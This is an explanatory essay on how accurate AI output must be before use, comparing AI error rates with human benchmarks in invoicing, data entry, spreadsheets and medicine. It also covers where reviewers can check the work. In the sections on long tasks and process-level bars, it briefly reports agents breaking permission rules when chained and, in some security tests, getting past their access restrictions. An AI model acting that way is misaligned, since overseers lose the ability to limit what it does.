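# How accurate AI output must be before it is used, and where people should check it

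## What an accuracy bar measures and where a reviewer can stand

An accuracy bar is the share of an AI system's outputs that must be right before an organisation may use the system for a given job. The outputs might be captions, diagnoses, invoice records or lines of code. People disagree about how high the bar should be. Some would wait until the AI is almost never wrong. Others would use it once it is more accurate than the people who do the job now, or earlier, to produce first drafts that a person corrects.

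All of these positions are held outside academia. Canada's broadcasting regulator, the CRTC (2026), will require streaming services to caption their new original pre-recorded programmes with 100% accuracy, though it declined to set any figure for live ones. In *What do we need to know about accuracy and statistical accuracy?* (2023), the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), asks only that AI systems that make inferences about people be accurate enough for their purpose. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of AI models on professional tasks, examines whether models with a human overseer could do the work more cheaply and quickly than experts working unaided.

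### Errors before and after a check

The error rate is the share of outputs that are wrong before anyone checks them. A checker finds and corrects some of the wrong ones, and the share that the checker gets is the catch rate. Escaped errors are the rest: wrong outputs that pass the check, or never go through one, and end up in use. As a share of all outputs,

escaped errors = error rate × (1 − catch rate)

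Suppose an AI system copies the contents of 10,000 invoices into a company's accounts and gets 2% of them, or 200, wrong. A reviewer who catches 70% of those leaves 60 uncorrected, and one who catches 40% leaves 120. If a clerk working alone, without AI, would get 100 wrong, the human benchmark is 1%. This benchmark is the error rate of the people who would otherwise do the work, under the same conditions.

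| Who handles the 10,000 invoices | Wrong invoices in the accounts |
|---|---|
| AI, no check | 200 |
| AI, reviewer catches 40% | 120 |
| AI, reviewer catches 50% | 100 |
| Clerk alone | 100 |
| AI, reviewer catches 70% | 60 |

So the same AI, with the same error rate, is more accurate than the clerk with one reviewer and less accurate with another. It matches the clerk when the reviewer catches 50% of its errors. In general, the catch rate needed to match the clerk is 1 − (human benchmark ÷ AI error rate). If the AI got 4% wrong, the reviewer would have to catch 75% of its errors, and if it got 1% wrong, it would match the clerk without any review.

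The company can also use the formula to work out the accuracy bar from the result it wants. Say it wants at least 99% of the invoices in its accounts to be right. With no reviewer, the AI has to be 99% accurate. With a reviewer who catches 70% of errors, the AI can be wrong about 3.3% of the time (3.3% × 0.3 is roughly 1%), so the bar drops to about 96.7%. Two people who disagree about whether 97% is good enough may therefore disagree only about how many errors the reviewer will catch.

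The 70% and 40% catch rates are illustrative, and real checkers' rates are harder to pin down. The example also leaves out what checking costs and assumes that the reviewer never introduces an error into a correct invoice. If the better reviewer wrongly changes one in 200 of the 9,800 correct invoices, that adds 49 errors. The total rises from 60 to 109, which is more than the clerk's.

### What "99% accurate" leaves open

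The meaning of a 99% accuracy bar depends on what is being counted. For invoices, the unit is often the field, such as the date, account number or total, rather than the whole invoice. *Multi-Modal Vision vs. Text-Based Parsing* (2025), a benchmark of AI invoice readers, defines overall accuracy as correct fields divided by all fields. *Invoice Information Extraction* (2025) uses the same definition for a tool called LlamaExtractor and reports 94% accuracy overall and 91% for line items, the rows that list what the customer bought.

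If an invoice had ten fields and errors fell on them independently, 94% accuracy per field would mean that only 54% of invoices were entirely correct (0.94 to the power 10). The true share is probably higher, because errors cluster. *Information Extraction from Electricity Invoices with General-Purpose Large Language Models* (2026) identifies layout as the main thing that makes an invoice hard to read, so an awkward layout should cause several errors in the same invoice. Still, accuracy per field and accuracy per invoice differ widely. For only 2% of invoices to contain an error, as in the example, the AI would have to get each of ten independent fields right 99.8% of the time.

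The same multiplication applies, more brutally, to agents: AI systems that carry out a task in many steps and act through software tools. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, set out the arithmetic. If a system gets each step right with probability p, it gets t steps in a row right with probability p to the power t. At 99% per step, a 100-step task comes out right about 37% of the time. Turned around, the number of steps a system can complete with success rate s is

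H = ln(s) ÷ ln(p)

which gives even odds on a task of about 69 steps at 99% per step, and about 693 steps at 99.9%. A gain of 0.9 percentage points, which looks like nothing on a scoreboard, buys tasks ten times as long. (To get the whole 100-step task right 99% of the time, the system needs about 99.99% per step.)

When 1% of steps are wrong, a reviewer who checks only finished 100-step tasks, rather than each step, will be looking at tasks of which 63% have failed. Even if the reviewer catches 70% of those failures, the ones that get through will make up 19% of all tasks.

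The formula assumes that every step has the same chance of success whatever came before it, and that a single mistake makes the whole task fail. Sinha and colleagues adopt both assumptions for illustration only, then show that the first is false. They gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with numbers, and had them keep a running total as the words came in, one per turn. All but the two smallest models were near-perfect on the first step, but within 15 turns even the best of the group, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no mistakes. Accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on, partly because the models were reading their own earlier mistakes. When the researchers planted more errors in the history, accuracy at turn 100 fell further. Models that reason before they answer did not have this problem, and the best of those in 2025, GPT-5, completed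 more than 2,100 steps in one go.

So the 37% can be too optimistic. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a synthesis of research on agent failures, also describes success on long tasks falling faster than a constant error rate would predict, and suggests that one reason may be that most agents are bad at noticing and undoing early mistakes. The 37% can also be too pessimistic. The method in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) breaks a task into the smallest possible pieces so that the model can work on one at a time, and it completed a million steps without a mistake. Under the simple formula, a 50% chance of doing that would require an error rate below one in 1.4 million steps.

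An overall accuracy figure also doesn't distinguish false alarms from misses. If one invoice in 100 is fraudulent, a fraud filter that passes every invoice is 99% accurate but catches no fraud. In the ICO's example, 90% of emails are spam, so a filter that labels everything as spam is 90% accurate but delivers no genuine mail. The ICO therefore recommends separate figures for false alarms and misses. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are flagged correctly, so if nine out of ten messages flagged as spam are spam, precision is 90%. Recall is the share of all real cases that the system finds, so a filter that finds seven out of ten spam messages has 70% recall. Which measure matters more depends on who is harmed by each kind of error. A CV filter that lets an unqualified candidate through wastes the employer's time on an interview, while one that rejects a qualified candidate denies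 that person a chance at a job, and quite possibly nobody ever finds out.

The ICO also warns that on subjective questions, such as whether a post is offensive, "accuracy" may just mean agreement with whoever labelled the test data. It adds that an accuracy figure measured on last year's customers can become outdated as the customers change.

Errors also differ in how much damage they do, and Canada rewrote its rules for live television captions to account for this. From 2012 the CRTC required live English captions to match the spoken words 95% of the time. Broadcasters reported in 2014 that they could not reach that figure and that every English-language broadcaster was in breach of its licence. The CRTC (2019) replaced the requirement with a weighted score and set the bar at 98 out of 100. An evaluator adds up deductions for errors, subtracts them from the number of captioned words, and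 divides the result by the number of words. The evaluator deducts 0.25 for a slip that viewers can mentally correct, 0.5 for a garbled phrase they can't decipher, and a full point for a caption that reads well but is false, because viewers can't tell that it is wrong. Over 1,000 words, a score of 98 allows 80 harmless slips or 20 false statements.

That is an improvement on counting words, but the weights stop at four to one. An agent with access to a company's files can make a formatting slip or delete a database, and no sensible ratio can compare the two. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes agent failures as mostly benign, with a few catastrophes. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) scores 15 models on consistency, robustness and predictability. It leaves safety out of the combined score, out of concern that an average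 would hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1%, and treats safety as a hard limit instead. An accuracy bar for work with that risk needs at least two numbers, one for errors in general and a far stricter one for catastrophic ones.

### Where a reviewer can stand

Rabanser and colleagues also observe that an agent which succeeds on 90% of tasks, and fails unpredictably on the rest, may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system. With an assistant, a person approves the work before it takes effect. The stock phrase for this, "a human in the loop", covers several quite different arrangements, which Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, sort by what happens if the person does nothing. At a gate, nothing goes out until the person acts, as when a manager must approve each payment. With a switch, the output goes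 out unless the person steps in, as when a payment goes through if the manager doesn't veto it within ten minutes.

The simplest gate is to have a person approve every output. *I have a front-row seat to Norway's cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment* (Trattner, 2026) describes this approach at VG, Norway's largest newspaper, where an AI model suggests a headline, search terms and other details for each of about 200 new articles a day. A second model checks the suggestions before a journalist sees them (in October it rejected about one in six, across all the newsrooms on the system). The journalist then checks them, and in some newsrooms an editor does too. At a sister paper, Bergens Tidende, an editor guesses that about one AI-written summary in ten needs a fix, usually for clumsy grammar or a missed main point. Trattner's research centre gets funding from the papers' owner, so this account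 comes from a sympathetic source. The known weakness of this arrangement is that approval tends to become a formality when reviewers have too much to read or the output is fluent enough, according to *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in AI applications.

A reviewer can instead check only the outputs that a rule or the system itself flags, which is one form of selective review. In facial recognition, for example, the software often proposes a match and a person checks it before anyone acts. CU Boulder Today's *Think a human reviewer can catch an AI mistake?* (2026) reports that people vary widely in their ability to tell faces apart, so how much this review helps depends partly on the reviewer. It also depends on the flag. An obvious flag for invoices is a failed sum, since the net amount, tax and rounding should add up to the gross. This check catches a misread total but not a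 wrong supplier name. If the flags pick up 160 of the 200 wrong invoices, the other 40 get through no matter how good the reviewer is.

An audit checks a sample of the work afterwards. Canadian broadcasters, for example, must have evaluators score ten minutes of captions from each of two live English-language programmes every month. A strict audit would use a random sample, but the regulator, the CRTC, lets broadcasters choose the genre of at least one of the programmes. The scoring takes skill. In the trial that preceded the rule, evaluators with three hours' training gave inconsistent results, and the CRTC now requires certified evaluators. An audit corrects very little by itself. Checking 500 of the 10,000 invoices at random would find about ten wrong ones and leave about 190 in the accounts. It would also give the company an estimate of the error rate, which it needs for the formula.

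The switch is the position of a person who watches the AI and can intervene. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that picks its own route around traffic while the person inside can overrule it. The same person might also have to confirm each lane change, which is a gate. In an emergency, the car might brake too fast for anybody to intervene, so the person can only adjust the braking settings beforehand. One person can therefore hold all three positions in the same car. The power to intervene also varies in scope. In the hospital example in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a radiologist can override a single reading, a committee can restrict the AI to certain patients, and a clinical lead can suspend it.

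Last, a reviewer can hear appeals from people affected by the AI's output. Malaysia has proposed a right to human review by someone with both the authority and the competence to overrule the machine, according to the World Economic Forum's *Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment* (2026). The CRTC encourages a simpler version, the button that some streaming services give viewers to report bad captions. Appeals only catch errors that somebody notices and minds. Viewers won't report a false caption that reads perfectly well, the kind of error that loses a full point, and a supplier may not report that the AI has overpaid its invoice.

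## The case for demanding near-perfect output

Almost everyone who wants near-perfect output from AI wants it only for particular jobs, and several of them draw on fields that routinely measure failures. Rabanser and colleagues, who take their standards from aviation, nuclear power and car engineering, prefer a system that fails in expected ways to one that fails rarely but unpredictably. The reliability engineers Pan, Hong and Xie complain in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that average benchmark accuracy measures what a system can do, not how dependably it will do it in service. Naito (2026) argues in *Flow-by-Flow* that the number of serious failures is what matters in patent offices, courts and scientific journals, whether or not the AI errs less than people do. Schneier and Sanders (2025), who work in computer security, would confine AI decision-making to uses that suit its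 actual abilities in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*.

### Jobs that tolerate almost no error

The best-known limits on how often a failure may happen come from aviation. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidance for aircraft makers, sets stricter limits for failures with worse effects.

| Effect of the failure | Allowed rate per flight hour, roughly |
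|---|---|
| Minor: some discomfort, slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major: physical distress, much less margin for safety | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic: multiple deaths, usually the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

A billion hours is about 114,000 years of continuous flight. Software can make many decisions in each of those hours, so the error rate allowed per decision is even lower. If a system made one decision a second, and any wrong decision could bring the aircraft down, its error rate would have to be below about 3 in 10 trillion decisions.

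The target of one per billion flight hours for each kind of catastrophic failure was based on the existing accident record and a round number. In the 1960s the British regulator, then certifying Concorde, put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that the aircraft's own systems caused a tenth of them, or one per 10 million hours for all systems together. Checking every hazard against that total was impractical, so the regulator assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 kinds of catastrophic system failure and gave each an equal share, or one per billion hours.

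The aviation target also applies to particular failures, and the same table allows minor failures a million times as often as catastrophic ones. The FAA sets no figure for a broken entertainment screen. Citing aviation in support of near-perfect invoices or headlines applies the standard for catastrophic failures to less serious errors.

Naito's broader argument is about absolute numbers. If AI triples the applications that arrive at an agency and better screening halves the agency's error rate, harmful approvals still rise by half (3 × 0.5 = 1.5). The arithmetic is right, but it leaves out the many additional good applications the agency would presumably approve. Whether the trade is worth making depends on how much damage a wrong approval does. The argument is strongest where the damage is severe or irreversible and where anyone can submit as much as they like. Naito excludes AI-assisted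 diagnosis by a fixed medical staff, for instance, because the hospital's caseload determines the volume. Naito does not expect AI to become near-perfect in the fields the argument covers, and *Flow-by-Flow* instead proposes limiting how much material enters review.

### One flaw in every copy

Suppose 1,000 companies each employ a clerk, and each clerk has a 1% chance of misreading a new invoice layout. About ten companies will have a wrong entry. Now suppose all 1,000 use the same AI system, and there is a 1% chance that it will misread the layout. The expected number of wrong entries is still ten, but there is a 99% chance of none and a 1% chance of 1,000. Errors that occur together because the same or similar systems produced the outputs are called correlated errors.

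Copies of the same AI agent don't always behave identically. When Rabanser and colleagues ran AI agents five times on identical tasks, the agents often succeeded on one run and failed on another. A company might not want to rely on these chance differences for protection. It could instead use a different model from everyone else, or have a second model check the first. Since 2025, several groups have measured how much mistakes differ between models.

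Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, where random picking would give 33%. On another set it was 42% against 13%. More accurate models overlapped more, even when they came from different companies. On questions about Colombian law, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that erred chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% right, which was worse than the best single model, at 90.5%. (At least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but a vote has no way of telling which one.)

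Voting also can't produce the right answer to a question that every model gets wrong. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed the same 17 problems (5.2%), so no scheme that picks among their answers could exceed 94.8% on that test. Shared failure was more common on programming tasks (7.9%) and open-ended science questions (12.7%). Because the 5.2% is based on only 17 failures, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%. Some of the 17 may also be marking errors, although Chen had already regraded everything once after an earlier grader marked down wordy models.

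How much is a panel of models worth, then? Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used a standard formula from survey statistics. If k judges have errors with an average correlation of r, they carry as much information as

k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

independent judges. Kohli had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes nine judges worth about 2.2. At that correlation even an unlimited number would be worth only 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Human judges aren't independent either, but the same measure came out at about four to six for them. Forecasting shows a wider gap: *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 among three models on 568 questions, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people.

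For a company that has one model check another, the useful number is how often both accept the same false claim. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write it as

shared error = p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts. Take 10% and 5%. With independent errors, both models accept 0.5% of false claims, so the second model exposes 90% of the better model's errors by disagreeing. At a correlation of 0.25, about what Gorbett and colleagues measured in models' written answers, the shared error is 2.1% and the second model exposes only 57%. If the better model's errors are all shared, it exposes none. Choosing the second model from a different family barely helped. In tests that read the models' internal activity, it lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared error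 only fell from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another way of reading the activity it rose slightly.

This is good evidence against treating a second model as an independent check. It is weaker evidence for requiring near-perfect output, because correlation between errors doesn't increase the expected number of them. Correlation matters when many errors at once do more harm than the same errors spread out, as may be true in hiring. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the firms had ranked people at random. Random ranking is a harsh baseline, though, since 20 careful recruiters would also agree that some applicants were unsuitable. With invoices, repeated errors may even be preferable because they are easier to correct. An accountant who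 finds that the AI misreads one supplier's layout can correct every affected entry, but would have to find clerks' unrelated mistakes one by one.

### Errors in unexpected places

Schneier and Sanders argue that people have spent centuries building defences against the kinds of mistakes humans make. Casinos rotate their dealers because attention fades, and surgical teams count instruments because people forget them. These defences work because human errors follow a pattern in which they cluster at the edge of what someone knows and get worse with tiredness, and a person out of their depth in calculus will often admit it. Schneier and Sanders write that a language model might be as likely to get a calculus question wrong as to produce the claim that cabbages eat goats, and that its answers will sound equally confident in both cases.

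If that is right, an AI with the same error rate as a clerk is harder to check, because its errors aren't concentrated in the difficult invoices, where a reviewer might look hardest. But the essay relies more on examples than measurements, and it concedes that people share some of these strange behaviors. For example, rewording a question can change a model's answer, but it can also change people's answers in opinion polls.

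Later measurements suggest amending this argument. AI errors clearly aren't random, since 67 models all failed the same 17 problems, but they do seem to fall on different problems from the ones people find hard. Kohli's panel was 22 percentage points less accurate than nine independent judges with the same error rates should have been. Items on which human annotators disagreed, a reasonable proxy for difficulty, accounted for just 7% of that shortfall. When Kohli graded difficulty more finely, it accounted for no more than about a third on any of three datasets. Rabanser and colleagues found a similar unevenness in agents, which mostly coped with broken software tools but could fail when the same instruction was reworded.

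The point about confidence holds less well for recent models. Rabanser and colleagues report that these models' stated confidence matches their average success rate much better than it used to. Their ability to tell which particular answers are wrong has improved less evenly, and on one of the two benchmarks some of the newest models were worse at it. A system that abstains when it is likely to be wrong could reasonably face a lower accuracy bar, provided that somebody handles the cases it declines. Pan, Hong and Xie count it as a success when a system abstains or asks for a human instead of inventing a conclusion. The argument from unfamiliar errors therefore applies mainly to jobs where the AI always answers and the reviewer relies on instinct to decide what looks suspicious. It has little force where a mechanical test, such as adding up an invoice, finds strange errors as easily as ordinary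 ones.

### Long tasks

Small error rates also compound over long tasks, which is a sound argument for near-perfect steps when an agent works alone and its early mistakes are hard to undo. The argument weakens when something checks the work along the way. It also matters whether agents stay within their permissions. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* cites experiments in which agents passed work down a chain of other agents. In some of these arrangements, longer chains completed more of the work but broke more permission rules, so a standard based only on completed tasks would have favoured them.

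### What waiting costs

While a company waits for an AI to reach the bar, either people do the work or nobody does. If people do it, the errors that waiting adds are

(human benchmark − AI error rate) × number of outputs during the wait

Suppose a clerk gets 1% of invoices wrong and an AI gets 0.5% wrong, but the company won't use the AI until its error rate falls to 0.1%. At 10,000 invoices a month, waiting leads to 50 avoidable errors a month, or 1,200 over two years. If the AI is still less accurate than the clerk, waiting prevents errors instead. The same calculation applies to self-driving cars, with deaths in place of invoice errors.

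If nobody does the work, people go without. Canadian broadcasters couldn't get live captions to 95% accuracy, so a regulator that insisted on 100% would have faced mass violations or fewer captions. Naito acknowledges that limits on submissions have a similar drawback. They would fall partly on disadvantaged applicants in return for a few more years of proper review, and nobody can yet estimate the quantities that would show whether this is worthwhile.

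The calculation needs an error rate for the AI, however, and for a very good system that is surprisingly hard to get.

### Proving that a system is near-perfect

Suppose a tester runs an AI system on k cases, drawn at random from the real work, and finds no errors. If the true error rate is p, and the cases are independent, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p) to the power k. To be 95% confident, the tester asks how high p could be before a clean run became less than 5% likely:

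(1 − p)^k = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives k × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p. So

p ≈ 3 ÷ k

This is the rule of three, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Medical researchers use it to plan safety studies. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of an inhaled painkiller, calculated that finding no liver problems in 1,250 patients would show only that the rate was below 2.4 per 1,000.

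| Bar to demonstrate | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 99% accurate | 300 |
| 99.9% accurate | 3,000 |
| 99.99% accurate | 30,000 |
| One failure per billion hours | 3 billion hours |

A thousand aircraft flying day and night would take about 340 years to log 3 billion hours.

The test also often fails good systems. An AI with an error rate of 0.05%, half what a 99.9% bar allows, has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 cases without an error. To have a 95% chance of passing, it would need an error rate nearly 60 times lower than the bar allows. A tester who allows one error needs about 4,700 cases.

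A test that finds no errors may have missed some. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns reviewers of medical trials to ask how thoroughly anyone looked for harms. If the people marking an AI test catch only 70% of errors, the 3,000 cases needed rise to about 4,300. Common AI benchmarks are much smaller. Rabanser and colleagues used one with 165 tasks and another with 26 (after dropping tasks with faulty answers), so a perfect score on the larger would show only that the error rate was below about 1.8%. Test results also go out of date, because AI systems change often. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* recommends retesting whatever is affected by a change to the model, its instructions or its tools.

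All of this applies to other software too. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argued in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that it was often impossible to show that the most critical software met its requirements, more often than it was impossible to build software that met them. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 also recognises that testing can hardly establish ultra-high reliability. A bar of 99% or 99.9% for everyday work can therefore be tested with some patience, but nobody could show that a model alone met the bar for the most dangerous work.

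### A bar for the whole process

Aviation deals with this by applying the strict figure to the outcome and assuming that the parts will fail. The FAA tells designers to assume that any single component can fail on any flight, however unlikely, and to make sure that no such failure is catastrophic. A disaster then takes at least two failures. If a hidden fault is present at most one-thousandth of the time, and a second fault that is dangerous only in combination with it occurs once per million hours, the two together meet the one-in-a-billion target. Demonstrating the one-in-a-million rate takes 3 million hours without that fault, which the thousand aircraft would log in about four months.

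An office can do the same on a smaller scale. If an AI is 99% accurate and two independent checks each catch 90% of the errors that reach them, 0.01% get through. The process is 99.99% accurate although none of its parts comes close. For the worst errors, it can be better still to take away the means. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* suggests describing an agent's duties as carefully as a junior employee's while restricting its access as if it were untrusted software. An agent that has no permission to delete a database needs no test of how often it would choose to, provided that the restriction holds. (In some security tests, agents have got past theirs.)

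The demand for near-perfection is most defensible when it applies to the whole process, but it then depends on independent checks. The FAA requires manufacturers to look for shared causes of failure before they multiply failure probabilities together. A second language model used as a check would probably share some causes of failure with the first. A purchase-order match or a payment limit would be more independent, because neither relies on reading the invoice the way the AI does.

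The remaining option is to have a person catch the errors, but aviation is a less useful guide here than it seems. The FAA considers it infeasible to quantify how often crews make mistakes. Its safety analysis may assume that a crew responds correctly to a warning if the warning is recognisable and the response isn't too much work. AI errors seldom come with a warning, and a wrong invoice record looks much like a right one. An office that relies on a person to notice wrong records has to measure how often that person catches them.

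## The case for accepting what beats human work

People who would accept an imperfect AI point out that clerks and invoice checkers make mistakes too. They argue that if the work has to get done, an organisation should use the AI once its error rate falls below the human benchmark. The argument is most familiar from self-driving cars, where the benchmark is how often human drivers crash, but it also applies to typing, bookkeeping and diagnosis.

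### The best available human

The entrepreneurship professor Ethan Mollick named the idea in *The Best Available Human Standard*, a 2023 essay for the newsletter One Useful Thing. He compares the best AI someone can get at a particular time and place with the best person actually able to help. He suspects that AI may do better for a would-be founder with no experienced partner, or a manager with no coach. In both cases the user still makes the decisions, so a bad suggestion does limited damage.

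The standard is less strict than the word "best" suggests, because it compares the AI only with the humans a person can reach. A chatbot that gives mediocre medical advice fails the test for someone with a good doctor nearby, but might pass it for someone with no doctor at all. "For many people, the Best Available Human is nobody," Mollick writes. In that case the AI has to be better than doing nothing, and it isn't if its advice leaves people worse off. Mollick seems to accept this, because the essay lists education, health care and mental health as fields where many people lack experts, but Mollick judges that the AI of 2023 could not yet do any of them well or safely. Two years later, in a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, Mollick wrote that Google's Gemini 3 model "still needs a manager who can guide and check it".

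*Stop Complaining AI Isn't Perfect* proposes nearly the same test under the name "Best Available Human Option". Its author, McNeilly, who teaches at a business school, tells of a panellist who dismissed worries about AI-written student essays because AI would never write like Shakespeare, though students don't either. McNeilly blames this double standard on calculators, which trained people to treat a machine's wrong answer as a bug to be fixed. But he exempts air safety, nuclear power, certain medical procedures and criminal sentencing from the test. Defenders of near-perfection would draw up a similar list, so the two camps mostly disagree about ordinary work.

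### Copying data

Applying this argument to ordinary work requires knowing the human error rate, and few offices know theirs. Raymond Panko, who has studied spreadsheet errors for decades, argues that people notice very few of their own errors. In *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (2016), he adds that people remember the errors they catch, which leaves them overconfident about the rest. An office that relies on its staff's estimates of their own error rates will therefore require more accuracy from AI than it should.

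Copying data from a form is about the easiest case. *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research* (Garza, Williams and colleagues, 2023) pooled results from papers published between 1978 and 2008. A single person typing from a structured form got 0.29% of fields wrong. When two people typed the same form and a third settled the differences, 0.14% were wrong. The true rates are probably higher, because most of the papers were not controlled studies and research teams with messy data have little reason to report it.

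If an invoice has ten fields, each with an independent 0.29% chance of error, 2.9% of invoices typed once will contain a mistake. The clerk in the earlier examples does better, getting only 1% of invoices wrong.

There may be no typical clerk. *Development of a data collection and management system in West Africa* describes a project in which staff at four sites typed their data twice. On the first pass, the error rate was 0.015% of entries at one site and 2.12% at another, about 140 times higher for the same kind of work. A supervisor then corrected every mismatch between the two passes, and the recorded rate fell to zero, although a mistake that both typists made would not have shown up as a mismatch.

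Recent AI systems are in the same range. *FormBharo* (2026) tested models on filling in forms from spoken conversations in rural India. Working from a clean transcript, GPT-5.5 got 0.21% of answers wrong. With transcripts that software had made from real speech, the best models got 1.06% wrong. The first rate looks about equal to the lone typist's and the second looks worse, but the conditions differ because no typist had to listen to the recordings. On difficult handwriting, *WildHandBench* (2026) found that people still did better overall, scoring 77.1 against 71.9 for the best model. The model did better on plain text but much worse on tables.

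The most direct comparison can't yet show whether the machine beats human work, because nobody knows how often the human typists were wrong. In *The American Medical Directory Panel*, Dahl, Li and colleagues (2026) digitised two old registers of US doctors, with roughly 290,000 entries between them, and compared the results with a version that people had typed twice. A program with rules written by AI coding agents recovered about 97% of the human records, and combining it with a language model's reading of the pages raised that to about 98%. Processing cost about €0.03 a page, against €14.70 for the typists, leaving out engineering and review. The percentages measure only agreement with the typists. When the two versions disagree, the difference counts against the machine even if the typist misread the page, so a flawless machine would still score below 100%. Dahl and colleagues plan to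 settle the disagreements by checking the page images.

### Reading records

People do much worse when they have to find and interpret the information first. In Garza and colleagues' data, staff who pulled values out of patients' medical records got 6.57% of fields wrong, more than 20 times the rate for typing. Individual results ranged from 0.7% to 28%. Researchers who extract results from journal articles may do worse still. *Evaluating Data Abstraction Assistant, a novel software application for data abstraction* cites an estimated error rate of about 30% for a person working alone, regardless of experience, though that figure counts even small discrepancies as errors.

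AI has arguably caught up with people at extracting details from medical records, mainly because human accuracy is low. In *Cutting chart-review time and improving database accuracy in inflammatory bowel disease* (Neuse, Janssen and colleagues, 2026), two residents, a fellow and a medical student extracted details from patients' records by hand and got 68% right. MedGemma 3, a freely available model, got 69.3% right on a separate test with somewhat different questions. When the four people corrected the model's answers instead of starting from nothing, they got 89% right. Some of the 32% that people got "wrong" by hand must be disagreement about what the records mean, because independent raters agreed with one another only 70% of the time.

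The human records used to judge AI output also contain errors. In *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms*, a model gave a different value from the hospital's routine data in 8.6% of test cases. When people checked the notes, they found that about 7.5% of the routine data didn't match them. In *AI-Assisted Clinical Data Abstraction From Electronic Health Records*, a model found an outcome that human reviewers had missed. Tests that treat existing records as correct, as *Large language models for cancer registry abstraction* does for 5,939 patients, will tend to understate the AI's accuracy.

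### Spreadsheets and proofreading

Panko reports that people building spreadsheets on their own got 3.9% of cells wrong across 14 laboratory studies with 967 participants. Professional programmers have similar error rates per line of code, between 1.9% and 3.7% in four large collections of inspections. Small error rates compound when one cell feeds another, just as they do over an agent's steps. If a final figure depends on 25 cells, each with a 3.9% chance of being wrong, it will be wrong 63% of the time. Inspectors who spent days on each of 85 spreadsheets that organisations were using found errors in 94% of them.

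Measured error rates depend heavily on how thoroughly the work is checked. Panko's earlier *Spreadsheet Errors* (2008) counted 367 audited spreadsheets, of which only 24% had known errors, but most of the older audits used methods that would miss most mistakes. The more recent, better audits found errors in at least 86% of spreadsheets. A company that checks AI work more thoroughly than human work will make its staff look more accurate than they are, relative to the AI.

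Work on AI benchmarks is graded very thoroughly. In *MBABench-2.0* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026), the best AI agent passed 16% of 101 tasks that involved building a financial spreadsheet from scratch. To pass, the agent had to get every final answer right and meet nearly all of more than 100 criteria for layout, clarity and ease of revision. The results include no human score, but judging by Panko's figures, many professional spreadsheets would presumably fail too.

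*FrontierFinance* (Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) tested people as well as AI. Finance experts built ten financial models, taking 18 hours on average for each, and other experts graded the results strictly. The human work scored 77.2%, GPT-5.4 scored 70.9% and Opus 4.6 scored 61.8%. GPT-5.4 beat the human on three of the ten tasks and needed about an hour per task. The graders judged that one human spreadsheet, two of GPT-5.4's and six of Opus 4.6's would be quicker to rebuild than to repair. On these results, a company that required AI to outperform its experts would have kept the experts. Stronger AI models have come out since, so the six-point gap may already have closed.

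According to Panko, proofreaders catch 81% of simple spelling errors and 66% of harder ones. The AI figures are too old or too different to compare with these. In *Vision Language Models Are Not (Yet) Spelling Correctors* (2025), people looking for misspellings in a small set of images had a success rate of 92%, well above that of the models of the day. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), two older models found 12.1% of 145 known errors in scientific manuscripts, and 22.2% when told to verify the content. Those were mistakes in statistics and the like, which are also much harder for human proofreaders to catch than typos.

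### Medicine and law

Hospital coders translate patients' notes into standard codes for billing and statistics. Burns, Rigby and colleagues reviewed British studies of this work in *Systematic Review of Discharge Coding Accuracy* (2012) and found a median accuracy of 83%. In *The Frequency of Diagnostic Errors in Outpatient Care* (2014), Singh, Meyer and Thomas estimated that about one US adult in 20 experiences a diagnostic error in outpatient care each year.

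In the best-known AI comparison, a Microsoft-affiliated team gave 304 published teaching cases to 21 doctors, who diagnosed 20% of them correctly, and to an AI system, which diagnosed 80% to 85.5% correctly. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) points out that journals choose such cases because they are extreme, that the doctors were generalists, and that the researchers didn't let them search online or consult colleagues. The AI beat those doctors under those rules, but a real generalist with a baffling patient would look things up and then call a specialist, and the study didn't measure how often that works.

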